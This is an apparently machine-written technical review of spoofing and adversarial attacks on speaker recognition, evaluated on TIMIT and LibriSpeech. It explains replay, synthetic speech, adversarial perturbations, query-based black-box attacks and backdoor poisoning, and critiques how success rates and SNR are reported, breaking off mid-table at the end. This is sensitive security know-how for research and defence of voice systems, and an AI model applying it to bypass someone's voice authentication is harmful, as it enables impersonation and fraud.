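# Spoofing Tests of Speaker Recognition on TIMIT and LibriSpeech: Design, Success Rates and Limits

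## Speaker recognition and the ways it is attacked

Speaker recognition means automatically recognizing a person by voice. Phone makers, banks and forensic laboratories use it. Researchers have been fooling these systems since at least the 1990s, when they did it by playing back a recording. They have tested many of the newer attacks on one of two public collections of read English speech, TIMIT and LibriSpeech, and reported a success rate, the share of attempts that worked. That rate means little unless the reader knows what decision the system had to make and what the attacker could see and change.

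Speaker recognition has two main tasks, which *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) defines by their output. Speaker identification assigns an unknown voice to one of several enrolled speakers (people who have already given the system a sample of their speech). Speaker verification accepts or rejects a person's claim to be a particular speaker, such as "I am Ben". The two tasks can share almost all the processing before this final decision.

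### From waveform to score

A three-second recording at 16,000 samples a second, the rate of the LibriSpeech recordings, is a list of 48,000 numbers called the waveform. Older systems first convert the waveform into hand-designed features, most often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the spectrum of the sound in short overlapping slices. A neural network can also take the waveform directly. In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) split the waveform into overlapping 200-millisecond chunks and pass each chunk through 80 filters, each of which lets through one band of frequencies. Training sets only the lower and upper edges of each band. The trained filters clustered around the pitch of the voice and the main resonances of the vocal tract, roughly where a phonetician would look for differences between speakers.

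Further layers combine the filter outputs, and the last layer gives each chunk a probability for every speaker in the training set. SincNet averages these probabilities over the whole recording and picks the speaker with the highest average. It chose the wrong speaker for fewer than 1% of test sentences on both TIMIT (462 speakers) and LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers). The list of speakers is built into the network, so adding a person requires more training.

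Systems that must enrol new people usually stop one step earlier. They keep the vector of numbers that the network computes just before the speaker probabilities, or train a network to produce such a vector in the first place. This vector is the speaker embedding. Training pulls recordings of one person together and pushes different people apart, so a system can compare two voices by the angle between their embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *Enkidu* (2025), a work on protecting recordings against voice cloning, writes as

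sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Enrolling a speaker takes little computation and does not change the network. The low-power system in *HyVox* (2026) cuts 60 seconds of a person's speech into 29 overlapping windows, averages their embeddings, rescales the average to length one and stores it.

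The networks that produce embeddings have changed a great deal since the first attacks on them. In 2019 Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Who is Real Bob?*, still described the i-vector, a compact statistical summary of a voice, as the state of the art. Lepage and Dehak list it among the early methods, followed by the x-vector, which comes from a neural network, and by later networks such as ECAPA-TDNN. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov (2026), in *ReDimNet2*, report a verification error of 0.94% for a small ECAPA-TDNN and 0.29% for their largest model on the same test. These errors were measured on ordinary speech, and a model that distinguishes honest speakers very well can still be easy to attack.

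### Three decisions from the same scores

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have enrolled, and the system accepts a speaker only if their similarity score is at least 0.60, the threshold. Dan, who has not enrolled, speaks into the microphone, and his recording scores 0.35 against Ana, 0.20 against Ben and 0.10 against Carla.

In closed-set identification, the system applies no threshold and must choose someone on the list, so it names Ana, who has the highest score. Open-set identification also takes the highest score, but then compares it with the threshold. Ana's 0.35 is too low, so the system answers "none of them". Verification compares only the claimed speaker's score with the threshold. If Dan claims to be Ben, the system checks Ben's score of 0.20 and rejects the claim.

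Open-set identification can therefore fail in more ways than either of the other two tasks. *HyVox* counts the system as correct on an enrolled speaker only if it accepts the recording and picks the right name, and on a guest only if it rejects the recording.

Lowering the threshold turns away fewer genuine speakers but lets in more impostors. *Enkidu* uses a common method to set it, scoring many pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some not, and choosing the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The error at that point is the equal error rate, the figure quoted above for ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet2. Chen and colleagues instead chose thresholds that let through roughly one impostor recording in ten. This makes an attack easier, although they report that an equal-error setting changed their results little. Their thresholds were 1.45 for one model and 0.091 for another,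 so a raw score is meaningful only within the system that produced it.

### Four families of attack

Replay and mimicry need the least technology. A replay attack plays the system a recording of the victim. It works well against a system that accepts any sentence, and less well against one that requires a particular phrase, because the attacker then needs a recording of that phrase. Mimicry is much less reliable. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, explain that impersonators exaggerate accent, rhythm and choice of words, while recognition systems rely more on fine spectral detail. In one experiment they describe, attackers used a recognition system to find the target whose voice was closest to their own, but mimicking that target still did not raise the similarity score.

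The second family of attacks uses synthetic speech. Text-to-speech produces new sentences in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's. Neither technology was first developed for attacks, but many speech generators now take a speaker embedding as input, often much the same kind that the recognition system computes. Das and colleagues consider this convergence a threat in itself.

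An adversarial perturbation is a small signal added to an existing recording. If x is the waveform and δ the perturbation, the system receives x + δ, and the attacker looks for a δ that changes the decision while staying within a size limit. Chen and colleagues, for instance, limit how much each sample can change. Some attackers compute a new δ for each recording. Others look for a universal perturbation, which works when added unchanged to many recordings. This takes more work beforehand but very little during the attack. The attacker may send the altered file straight to the system or play it through a loudspeaker, where noise and echo can spoil the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks sending the file directly as the easiest route and the telephone network as the hardest.

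The last family of attacks tampers with the training data before the system is used. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) distinguish two methods in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*. An attacker can add recordings with false labels, such as Ana's speech labelled as Ben's, which an audit of the data may catch. Or the attacker can alter the audio slightly and leave the label correct, which is harder to find. Either method can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless a recording contains a trigger the attacker chose. The obstacle is that the attacker needs access to the training data or one of its sources.

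### The two senses of "spoofing"

Researchers who build detectors for fake speech use "spoofing" narrowly, to mean attacks with audio meant to sound like the victim. They meet mainly through ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes spoofing as masquerading as another individual and names four principal means: impersonation, replay, text-to-speech and voice conversion. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) gives "presentation attacks" as another name for spoofing.

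In its wider sense, spoofing covers any input made to cause a wrong decision about the speaker. Das and colleagues use the word this way when they class adversarial perturbations as spoofing. Such an input does not have to sound like the victim. For example, an attacker can perturb Ana's recording so that the system identifies the speaker as Ben, while a person in the room still hears Ana. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if people still hear the original speaker, and they tested this on 161 listeners. Listeners judged the speaker to be the same 54.6% of the time when comparing an ordinary recording with a perturbed one from the same original speaker, and 53.7% of the time when comparing two ordinary recordings of one speaker.

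That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the listeners were poor at matching voices to begin with. When the test used only perturbations strong enough to still work when played through a loudspeaker, 54.0% said the speakers were different, compared with 42.2% for ordinary pairs. The stronger perturbations therefore affected listeners' sense of who was talking, at least somewhat.

Research on synthetic-speech spoofing and research on adversarial attacks have begun to merge. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) included adversarial attacks in the challenge for the first time, as filters applied on top of synthetic speech. Adding such a filter made the least effective attack in their evaluation, a voice-conversion system, a greater threat.

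### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a tiny change to each sample of the waveform would move the score, then shift every sample slightly in the direction that helps the attack. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden, but the attacker may still learn a lot from the system.

If the system returns scores, the attacker can add random noise to a recording, see which noises raise Ben's score, and combine them to estimate the direction that could have been computed from the parameters. FAKEBOB, Chen and colleagues' attack, tries 50 noisy copies at every step, so one attack can take thousands of queries. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that cloud services often transmit the score even when the user's screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected", and that someone who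 controls the phone can read the score from its memory.

The search is slower when the attacker sees only the system's decisions, because most small changes don't affect the decision. An attacker who sees no output must prepare the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. It sometimes does, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

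Papers label these situations inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call an attack "black-box" whether the attacker sees scores or only decisions. Kamel and colleagues call access to scores "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for access to decisions only, while Das and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows some details of the system, such as which acoustic features it extracts. Two black-box success rates may therefore involve very different attackers, so it is safer to check what the system returned and how often the attacker could query it.

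An attacker can have the victim's voice without knowing the victim's system, or the reverse. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, replay needs a recording of the victim but no queries, while FAKEBOB, when used against verification, needs no recording but at least 10,000 queries.

Attackers also differ in what they count as success. A targeted attack must make the system recognize the voice as one chosen speaker, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The non-targeted aim is far easier, because a closed list of 462 speakers offers 461 wrong answers. In open-set identification, Chen and colleagues count a non-targeted attack as successful when the system accepts a stranger as anyone on the list. In verification, the distinction mostly disappears. Lan and colleagues treat every attack on verification as targeted, because the system only accepts or rejects a voice as that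 of one named person. Their definition leaves out attacks that get a genuine speaker rejected, which Kamel and colleagues class as untargeted.

### Why an attack can work on one task and fail on another

This example uses Ana, Ben and Carla again, with the threshold still at 0.60. An attacker wants the system to output "Ben" and perturbs two recordings, one of Ana and one of Dan, the stranger. The scores are invented, but the example follows the rules of the three tasks.

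| Recording | Ana | Ben | Carla | Closed-set | Open-set | Claim to be Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, unaltered | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Ana | none | rejected |
| Dan, perturbed | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.12 | **Ben** | none | rejected |
| Ana, unaltered | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Ana | Ana | rejected |
| Ana, perturbed | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.14 | Ana | Ana | **accepted** |

Dan's perturbed recording succeeds only in closed-set identification, where Ben's score just has to be the highest. Ana's perturbed recording succeeds only in verification, where Ben's score has to pass the threshold and the system ignores Ana's score. Both recordings fail in open-set identification, where Ben's score has to be the highest and also pass the threshold.

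Chen and colleagues build this into their attack as a shortfall that the attacker has to close. If S(Ben) is Ben's score, M is the highest score among the other enrolled speakers and θ is the threshold, the shortfall is M − S(Ben) in closed-set identification, θ − S(Ben) in verification and max(θ, M) − S(Ben) in open-set identification. For Dan's perturbed recording, it is −0.12 in closed-set identification and 0.15 in the other two tasks, so the attacker has closed the shortfall only in closed-set identification.

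An attacker with enough queries can often fool the system in all three tasks. FAKEBOB had a 99% success rate on each task against an i-vector system, but it needed an average of 124 steps for closed-set identification and about 85 for the other two. Closed-set attacks probably needed more steps because they started from recordings of enrolled speakers, whose high scores the target's score had to exceed, while the other attacks started from recordings of people who weren't enrolled. This difference may be specific to i-vectors, because the three tasks took almost the same number of steps against an older statistical model.

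Deployed systems also differ in ways unrelated to the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues prepared perturbed recordings on their own model and sent them to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure's open-set identification service matched 26 of 100 recordings to the chosen speaker. Its verification service accepted one of 200 and returned a "too noisy" error for 190 of the rest. The verification service also required fixed phrases, and the two tests used different speakers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the task alone.

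## The two corpora and the test split that attacks inherited

Engineers built TIMIT and LibriSpeech to develop speech recognition, which turns speech into text and ideally ignores who is talking. In 2018 Ravanelli and Bengio turned both collections into tests of speaker identification for their model SincNet, and in 2020 researchers studying attacks reused the tests and the trained model. The success rates they reported therefore depend on choices others had made for other purposes, such as how many seconds of speech the model gets from each person.

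### TIMIT

TIMIT takes its name from Texas Instruments (TI), which recorded the speech, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which transcribed it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the work, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released it on CD-ROM in October 1990. Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993) write in *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* that the corpus is meant for studying the sounds of speech and for developing and evaluating speech recognition.

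TIMIT has 630 speakers, 70% of them men. Each read ten sentences, which comes to about 30 seconds per person and five hours in all. Most worked for Texas Instruments, and many were new to the company and to Dallas. All were native speakers of American English. The compilers assigned them to dialect regions by where they had lived between the ages of 2 and 10, with a separate group for 33 people who had moved around a lot. They also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left those recordings off the disc.

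Recording conditions were very uniform. Speakers sat in a noise-isolated booth, wore a headset microphone and read prompts from a monitor. Their earphones played faint background noise, because people speak oddly in a room with no echo. If a speaker mispronounced a sentence, they read it again. TI also tried to keep the recording level constant. The table of speaker details lists one recording date per person, which suggests that each speaker came in only once.

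The ten sentences are of three kinds:

- All 630 people read the same two "dialect" sentences, one of which is "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that."
- Each person read five "compact" sentences, which MIT wrote to pack in many combinations of sounds. Seven people read each of these.
- Each person read three "diverse" sentences, taken from existing texts such as stage plays. Only one person read each of these.

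Garofolo and colleagues suggested dividing TIMIT's speakers into 462 for training and 168 for testing, with no overlap. This suits speech recognition, because a transcription system has to work on speakers it wasn't trained on. It doesn't work for closed-set speaker identification, where the model can only identify speakers from its training data.

### LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech is about 200 times as large as TIMIT and much less uniform. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (*Librispeech*, 2015) cut it from LibriVox audiobooks, in which volunteers read public-domain books aloud. Its subsets total 982 hours and 2,484 speakers, 1,201 women and 1,283 men. Each reader in the two cleaner training sets contributes at most 25 minutes, so that no single speaker dominates.

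The LibriSpeech volunteers recorded themselves, with no common booth or microphone. The compilers worked from MP3 files, so compression had already discarded some of the sound. The compilers removed a small number of recordings with severe quality problems.

LibriSpeech's speaker labels come from LibriVox's records of who read which chapter. To make sure each recording had a single reader, Panayotov and colleagues left out genres such as dramatic readings, ran software to detect speaker changes, and checked the remaining doubtful chapters by hand. They did this to keep speakers from appearing in both training and test data, but it also made the corpus usable for speaker recognition.

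To label the subsets "clean" or "other", the compilers used a speech recognizer trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal* to transcribe every speaker, then ranked the speakers by how many words it got wrong. The half with fewer errors became "clean" and the rest "other". These labels are easy to misread, since a speaker could land in "other" because of a noisy microphone, an unfamiliar accent or an unusual way of reading. On average the clean half has better sound and accents closer to US English, but Panayotov warns in the corpus's README file on Hugging Face that the method was very crude and not completely reliable. The README describes a list of readers with their gender and amount of audio, but mentions no accent labels.

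LibriSpeech does not mark recording sessions either. It sorts the audio into folders by reader and then by chapter, so the chapter is the closest substitute for a session, though a reader may have recorded two chapters on the same evening or months apart.

### The 2018 split

For TIMIT, Ravanelli and Bengio used the 462 speakers in the training part and left out the other 168. They dropped the two sentences that every speaker reads, because the model was supposed to recognize people whatever they said. They used five of each speaker's remaining eight sentences for training and three for testing, which gives 2,310 training sentences and 1,386 test sentences. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same counts for its attacks.

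For LibriSpeech, they pooled all 2,484 speakers from every subset. They randomly selected 12 to 15 seconds of training speech per speaker, and test sentences of 2 to 6 seconds. They trimmed silence from both ends of each recording and split it wherever the reader paused for more than 125 milliseconds, so many of these "sentences" are fragments. Li and colleagues count 14,481 sentences for training and 7,452 for testing, an average of three test sentences per speaker. The training speech totals between eight and ten hours, around 1% of the corpus.

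Ravanelli and Bengio call these conditions challenging but realistic. The shortage of training speech makes the task hard, and a real user might give a system only 15 seconds of speech. The test is easy in other ways, because the model was trained on every test speaker and everyone is reading aloud. On TIMIT, a speaker's training and test sentences were also recorded in the same booth, with the same microphone and probably on the same day, any of which could help the model for reasons unrelated to the voice.

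The SincNet paper also includes a verification test on LibriSpeech, with ten impostor recordings for every genuine one and impostors from outside the training list. SincNet had an equal error rate of 0.51% when it compared embeddings. The 2020 attacks on SincNet used only closed-set identification, not this test.

### How SincNet gets from a waveform to a name

An ordinary convolutional network slides a set of short filters along the waveform, and training adjusts every number in every filter. SincNet's 80 filters are each 251 samples long (about 16 milliseconds), so an ordinary layer of that size would have 80 × 251 = 20,080 numbers to adjust. SincNet has only 160, the lower edge f₁ and upper edge f₂ of each band, and computes the filters from them:

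g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x.

Here n is the position within the filter. The first term lets through everything below f₂ and the second everything below f₁, so subtracting the second from the first leaves only the band between f₁ and f₂. A perfect filter would be infinitely long. Cutting it to 251 samples lets some sound from outside the band leak through, and SincNet reduces the leakage by fading out the ends of the filter. Before training, the 80 bands follow the mel scale, which puts more of them at low frequencies.

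Two ordinary convolutional layers follow this layer, then three layers of 2,048 units each, and then the output layer. Every step is differentiable, which training and white-box attacks both require.

Each 200-millisecond chunk holds 3,200 samples. The published paper gives the overlap between neighbouring chunks as 10 milliseconds, but the README in the *SincNet* GitHub repository gives it as 190, which means a new chunk starts every 10 milliseconds. The README is almost certainly right, because *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which used the released model, also describes a 10-millisecond step. With that step, a three-second sentence gives 281 chunks.

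A fifth-of-a-second chunk of speech reveals little about the speaker because it may contain a single vowel, or mostly the hiss of an "s". On TIMIT, SincNet named the wrong speaker for 33.0% of these chunks, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. Averaging the chunk probabilities over a whole sentence reduces SincNet's error to 0.85%.

Averaging helps this much because the wrong answers are usually scattered. Suppose the model gets 93 of the 281 chunks in Ana's sentence wrong. If those errors are spread over thirty other people, none of them comes near Ana's average. The model gets the sentence wrong only if one particular person keeps receiving a high probability throughout. Neighbouring chunks share 95% of their sound, so the 281 predictions aren't independent, but a three-second sentence still contains 15 chunks that don't overlap.

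The training log on GitHub shows the effect clearly. An epoch here is one round of training.

| Epoch | Test chunks with the wrong speaker | Test sentences with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 43.9% | 0.9% |
| 360 | 42.0% | 0.6% |

At epoch 8 the model identified the speaker correctly for 93% of sentences, even though it misclassified most chunks. The run in this log also ended with a higher chunk error than the published result (42% against 33%) but a slightly lower sentence error, so chunk error is a poor guide to the final decision.

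By the end of the same run, the model got only about 1% of its *training* chunks wrong. The gap between 1% and 42% means that it had nearly memorized the 15 seconds or so it had of each person and was much less reliable on new speech. The low sentence error hides this. Such a model is plausibly easier to fool than a sentence error below 1% suggests, although the log alone can't show this. An attacker has to shift the average over the chunks, which ordinary errors rarely do but which a perturbation can do by pulling every chunk slightly towards the same wrong speaker.

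### Clean errors, published and released

The clean error is the share of test sentences that a model gets wrong when nobody is attacking it. SincNet's published clean errors are 0.85% on TIMIT and 0.96% on LibriSpeech. Networks using conventional spectral features had errors of 0.86% on TIMIT and 1.55% on LibriSpeech. The 0.01-point difference on TIMIT amounts to less than one sentence out of 1,386.

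The models that Li and colleagues attacked had different error rates on clean speech, 1.52% on TIMIT and 0.30% on LibriSpeech. That is 21 misclassified sentences instead of about 12 on TIMIT, and about 22 instead of 72 on LibriSpeech. In *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, they note the TIMIT mismatch and say only that the model is the one its author released.

In the last 40 epochs of the GitHub log, the sentence error on TIMIT varied from 0.51% to 0.94% across checkpoints. An error of 1.52% is outside that range, so the released file probably came from a different run or an earlier stage of training. The LibriSpeech model is harder to trace because the README links only to a trained TIMIT model and offers the LibriSpeech data on request.

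The attacked models therefore weren't quite the ones in the SincNet paper, and 1.52% is the right baseline for those TIMIT attacks. These differences matter little when an attack raises the error to 90% or more.

### Why attack researchers kept using them

Attack studies probably use these two corpora largely because they are convenient. Anyone can download LibriSpeech for free, and OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page gives its licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows reuse with attribution. TIMIT requires a user agreement with its distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium, according to its catalogue entry, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993). It isn't free, but it is cheap, and ISLRN's registry entry of the same name (2014) lists a fee of 250 US dollars for non-members. Many university speech groups probably already had a copy.

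SincNet's code saved further work because the repository uses TIMIT as its worked example and includes the file lists, settings and a trained model. Training that model took only about 24 hours on one graphics card, but an attacker who downloads it can skip this step. The model also takes the raw waveform as input, so a researcher can compute a perturbation directly on the audio without a separate feature extractor.

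Reusing a test split also makes results comparable. Li and colleagues wrote two attack papers in 2020 using the same 1,386 TIMIT sentences and the same released model, so readers can compare the results directly. They describe the first as establishing a benchmark. Once a few such results exist, a new attack tested on a different corpus has no published result to improve on, and reviewers will ask why it used that corpus. But a weakness peculiar to one model or split can be mistaken for a general finding because every paper repeats it.

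### The subsets with 251 and 10 speakers

Later attack studies mostly kept LibriSpeech but dropped the SincNet split. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Jati, Hsu and colleagues thought earlier tests were too small, and noted that the FAKEBOB experiments had only five test speakers. They used LibriSpeech's 100-hour clean training subset, which has 125 women and 126 men. They put 90% of each person's recordings in the training set and 10% in the test set, and kept this split for all experiments.

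*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same design, with 25,652 training recordings and 2,887 test recordings. The recordings average 12.3 seconds, which gives about 21 minutes of training speech per person, 80 to 100 times as much as SincNet was trained on.

They also built a much smaller set so they could attack systems that enrol new people as well as networks with a fixed list of speakers. They drew five men and five women at random from the "other" development and test subsets, none of whom are among the 251. They used each speaker's ten longest recordings for enrolment and 100 others, averaging 4.3 seconds, for testing. Panayotov and colleagues had chosen speakers who were hard to transcribe for the "other" subsets, but an i-vector system still identified the right one of the ten in 99.8% of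 the test recordings.

| Test set | Speakers | Speech available per speaker | Test recordings | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, SincNet split | 462 | 5 sentences, about 15 seconds | 1,386 | 0.85% published, 1.52% attacked model |
| LibriSpeech, SincNet split | 2,484 | 12–15 seconds | 7,452 | 0.96% published, 0.30% attacked model |
| LibriSpeech, 251 speakers | 251 | about 21 minutes | 2,887 | about 6% (Jati and colleagues) |
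| LibriSpeech, 10 speakers | 10 | 10 recordings, about 72 seconds | 1,000 | 0.2% (Chen and colleagues, 2022) |

The 6% in the third row looks odd next to the others, given how much more training speech the model had. Jati and colleagues used a small network with 219,000 parameters, so the figure probably reflects the network more than the speakers.

"Tested on LibriSpeech" can thus mean a choice among ten people or among 2,484. On a short list, the nearest wrong speaker is likely to sound less like the right one, so a non-targeted attack may have to change the audio more. On a long list, a targeted attack has to make the target speaker outscore far more people. A success rate from one of these sets doesn't carry over to another, even for the same attack.

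### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Speaker recognition itself has largely moved to other data. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), most verification systems are now compared on VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 recordings of 1,251 celebrities, taken from YouTube videos. Its three standard tests are Original, Extended and Hard. When SincNet came out, Ravanelli and Bengio said they would like to try VoxCeleb next.

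VoxCeleb is much harder than LibriSpeech. An i-vector system had an equal error rate of 8.8% on VoxCeleb's Original test, while Ravanelli and Bengio's best i-vector system had 1.1% on LibriSpeech. The systems and their training data differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, VoxCeleb's celebrity interviews have background noise and span different rooms and years, unlike most of LibriSpeech's audiobook readings.

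The usual models have also changed. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) treats three as well established: ECAPA-TDNN, ReDimNet, and a combination of ECAPA-TDNN with WavLM, a large network first trained on speech without speaker labels. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* uses ECAPA-TDNN, even though better models exist, because the code is easy to get and the results can be reproduced. Attack researchers chose SincNet for much the same reason. WavLM is also the common starting point for the systems compared in *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (2025), again on VoxCeleb.

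Developers usually train these models on VoxCeleb2, a companion collection, and increasingly add other data. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list results for W2V-BERT 2.0, a network with 587 million parameters. Trained on VoxCeleb2 alone, it had an error of 0.38% on the Original test. Adding another collection, VoxBlink2, lowered its error to 0.14% on the Original test and 0.73% on the Hard test. Their own newest model, from September 2026, still makes its largest errors on impostors who resemble the target and on recordings that the researchers deliberately degraded.

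LibriSpeech is still used for training. For example, the WavLM network in *Kinship Verification Using Voice* was pretrained on it before any speaker labels were introduced. As a test of speaker recognition, however, LibriSpeech now appears mainly in research on attacks and defences.

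## How attack success and sound quality are scored

An adversarial perturbation has to change the model's decision without changing the sound much, so attack studies usually report a success rate and at least one measure of sound quality. Studies define these measures differently. The differences often change the results by a fraction of a percentage point, but in two 2020 papers by Li and colleagues they make the strength of the perturbations hard to determine.

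### Success rates in identification

For non-targeted attacks on SincNet, Li and colleagues report the sentence error rate:

SER = test sentences given a wrong speaker / all test sentences.

Other papers report the same quantity under different names. In their 2022 study of defences, Chen and colleagues use 100% minus the model's accuracy on attacked speech, which equals the SER in closed-set identification. *FoolHD* (2020), a paper on hard-to-hear perturbations, divides the number of recordings that mislead the model by the number attacked. *Self-attention is What You Need to Fool a Speaker Recognition System*, a later paper by Wang, Li and colleagues on attacking SincNet, does the same.

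If a study attacks its whole test set, this rate includes sentences that the model got wrong before anyone attacked it. Against the released TIMIT model, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 1.52%, the model's clean error. *FoolHD* deals with this by also giving the model's accuracy on the original recordings. *SA* (2022), a work on fooling detectors of synthetic speech, builds a correction for such recordings into the success rate itself. If the clean error is e and the attack leaves the existing mistakes wrong, the success rate on correctly recognized speech is

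(SER − e) / (1 − e).

The correction barely changes the score of a strong attack, lowering an SER of 97.0% on TIMIT to 96.9%, but it can matter a lot for a weak one. On the LibriSpeech model with a clean error of about 6%, an SER of 15% would become 9.6%, because two in five of the "successes" were already errors without the attack.

For targeted attacks, Li and colleagues use the prediction target rate:

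PTR = test sentences assigned to the chosen speaker / all test sentences.

The denominator includes the target's own sentences, which the model should assign to the target anyway. TIMIT has three such sentences, or 0.22% of the total. On the ten-speaker LibriSpeech set they would make up 10%, so a study using that set should leave them out.

Success rates for two-stage attacks may also be calculated over fewer recordings. *SA* reports a transfer success rate, the chance that a recording that fools one model also fools another, and multiplies it by the success rate on the first model to get the full rate. If 80% of recordings fool the first model and half of those fool the second, the full rate is 40%, and a reader who sees only the 50% transfer rate will overestimate the attack. Backdoor studies likewise count only recordings that contain the trigger.

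Readers can check a reported percentage by working out whether it matches a whole number of sentences. The best rate Wang and colleagues report, 99.83%, does not, because 1,383 successes out of 1,386 would be 99.78% and 1,384 would be 99.86%. They may have averaged several runs, or counted shorter pieces, since they cut the recordings to a fixed length.

### What guessing would score

Suppose an attack leaves the model with no information about the speaker, so that it picks a name at random from a list of N. It will be right once in N times, which gives an SER of 1 − 1/N. It will also pick the attacker's target once in N times, so the PTR is 1/N.

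| Test set | Speakers | SER from guessing | PTR from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, small set | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| LibriSpeech, 100-hour subset | 251 | 99.60% | 0.40% |
| TIMIT, SincNet split | 462 | 99.78% | 0.22% |
| LibriSpeech, SincNet split | 2,484 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

A non-targeted success rate of 99% on TIMIT is therefore slightly below what an attacker would get by drowning the recording in loud static. In their paper on universal perturbations, Li and colleagues acknowledge that intense random noise also produces a high SER, and that the SER alone is not enough evidence that their model learned anything. They therefore compare the attack with random noise of the same strength. Without that comparison, a non-targeted result shows that the model can fail, but not that the attack works better than noise.

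Targeted attacks are much less likely to succeed by accident. Random guessing would assign about three of the 1,386 TIMIT sentences to the target speaker, so even a PTR of 20% would be far above chance.

An attacker can get a high PTR by choosing the target after seeing the model's answers. A damaged model may give the same answer to everything instead of guessing evenly, in which case its SER is still 99.78%, but its PTR is 100% for one speaker and zero for the other 461. Something like this partly happens in practice. On the project page for *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, Li and colleagues list ten non-targeted examples, and the model assigned seven of them to the same woman. On the page for *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generation for Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues list ten more, and the model assigned six to one speaker. Li and colleagues avoided the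 problem by selecting five targets at random and reporting the result for each.

For strangers, the chance level in closed-set identification can be 100%. The system has to name someone on its list, so a stranger who doesn't need to pass as a particular person succeeds just by speaking. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) leaves this non-targeted attack out of its list of the combinations of task, speaker and goal that an attacker could face.

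### Success rates in verification

For verification, Chen and colleagues list two attacks in *AS2T*, one that gets a stranger accepted and one that gets the genuine speaker rejected. If the threshold is θ, the success rate of the first attack is the false acceptance rate:

FAR(θ) = attacked impostor recordings scoring at least θ / all attacked impostor recordings.

The second attack's success rate is the false rejection rate, the share of attacked genuine recordings that score below θ.

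The chance level here depends on the threshold, not the number of speakers. If a system accepts 10% of ordinary impostor recordings, as the systems in the original FAKEBOB experiments roughly did, an attack with a 10% success rate is no better than chance. At a threshold that accepts 1%, the same success rate would be ten times the chance level.

Some studies report the change in equal error rate (EER) instead:

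change in EER = EER on attacked speech − EER on clean speech.

Lan and colleagues class this as an indirect measure because the EER describes the system, and the attack's effect is measured only by the change in EER. Another drawback is that the evaluator chooses a new threshold after the attack. In a hypothetical system, both error rates are 1% at a threshold of 0.60. An attack raises impostors' scores, and the false acceptance rate at that threshold becomes 90%. To find the new EER, the evaluator raises the threshold until the two error rates are equal again. If this happens at 0.75, where 30% of attacked impostors still pass and 30% of genuine speakers fail, the EER has risen by only 29 points.

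Both numbers are correct, but only the first measures how often the attack succeeds against a working system, because a real system doesn't move its threshold when an attack begins. The EER is more useful for judging whether any threshold would have helped. At an EER of 50%, the scores no longer separate impostors from genuine speakers, and above 50%, impostors using the attack tend to score higher than the genuine speakers.

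### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation. If P is the average of the squared samples, then

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_perturbation).

Chen and colleagues' defence study and Wang and colleagues both use this definition. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses 20 log₁₀ of the ratio of the two signals' Euclidean norms (the square root of the sum of squared samples). The two forms give the same number because power grows with the square of amplitude, which turns the factor of 10 into 20. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, at 40 dB a hundredth and at 60 dB a thousandth.

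Li and colleagues print a different formula in each of their 2020 papers, and neither is the standard one. The formula in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition* squares the power ratio before taking the logarithm, which doubles every result. The one in the paper on universal perturbations is 10 log₁₀ of the ratio of norms, which halves every result.

| Attack and corpus | Reported SNR | PESQ | Standard SNR, if the code matches the printed formula |
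|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker network, TIMIT | 57.2 dB | 4.20 | 28.6 dB |
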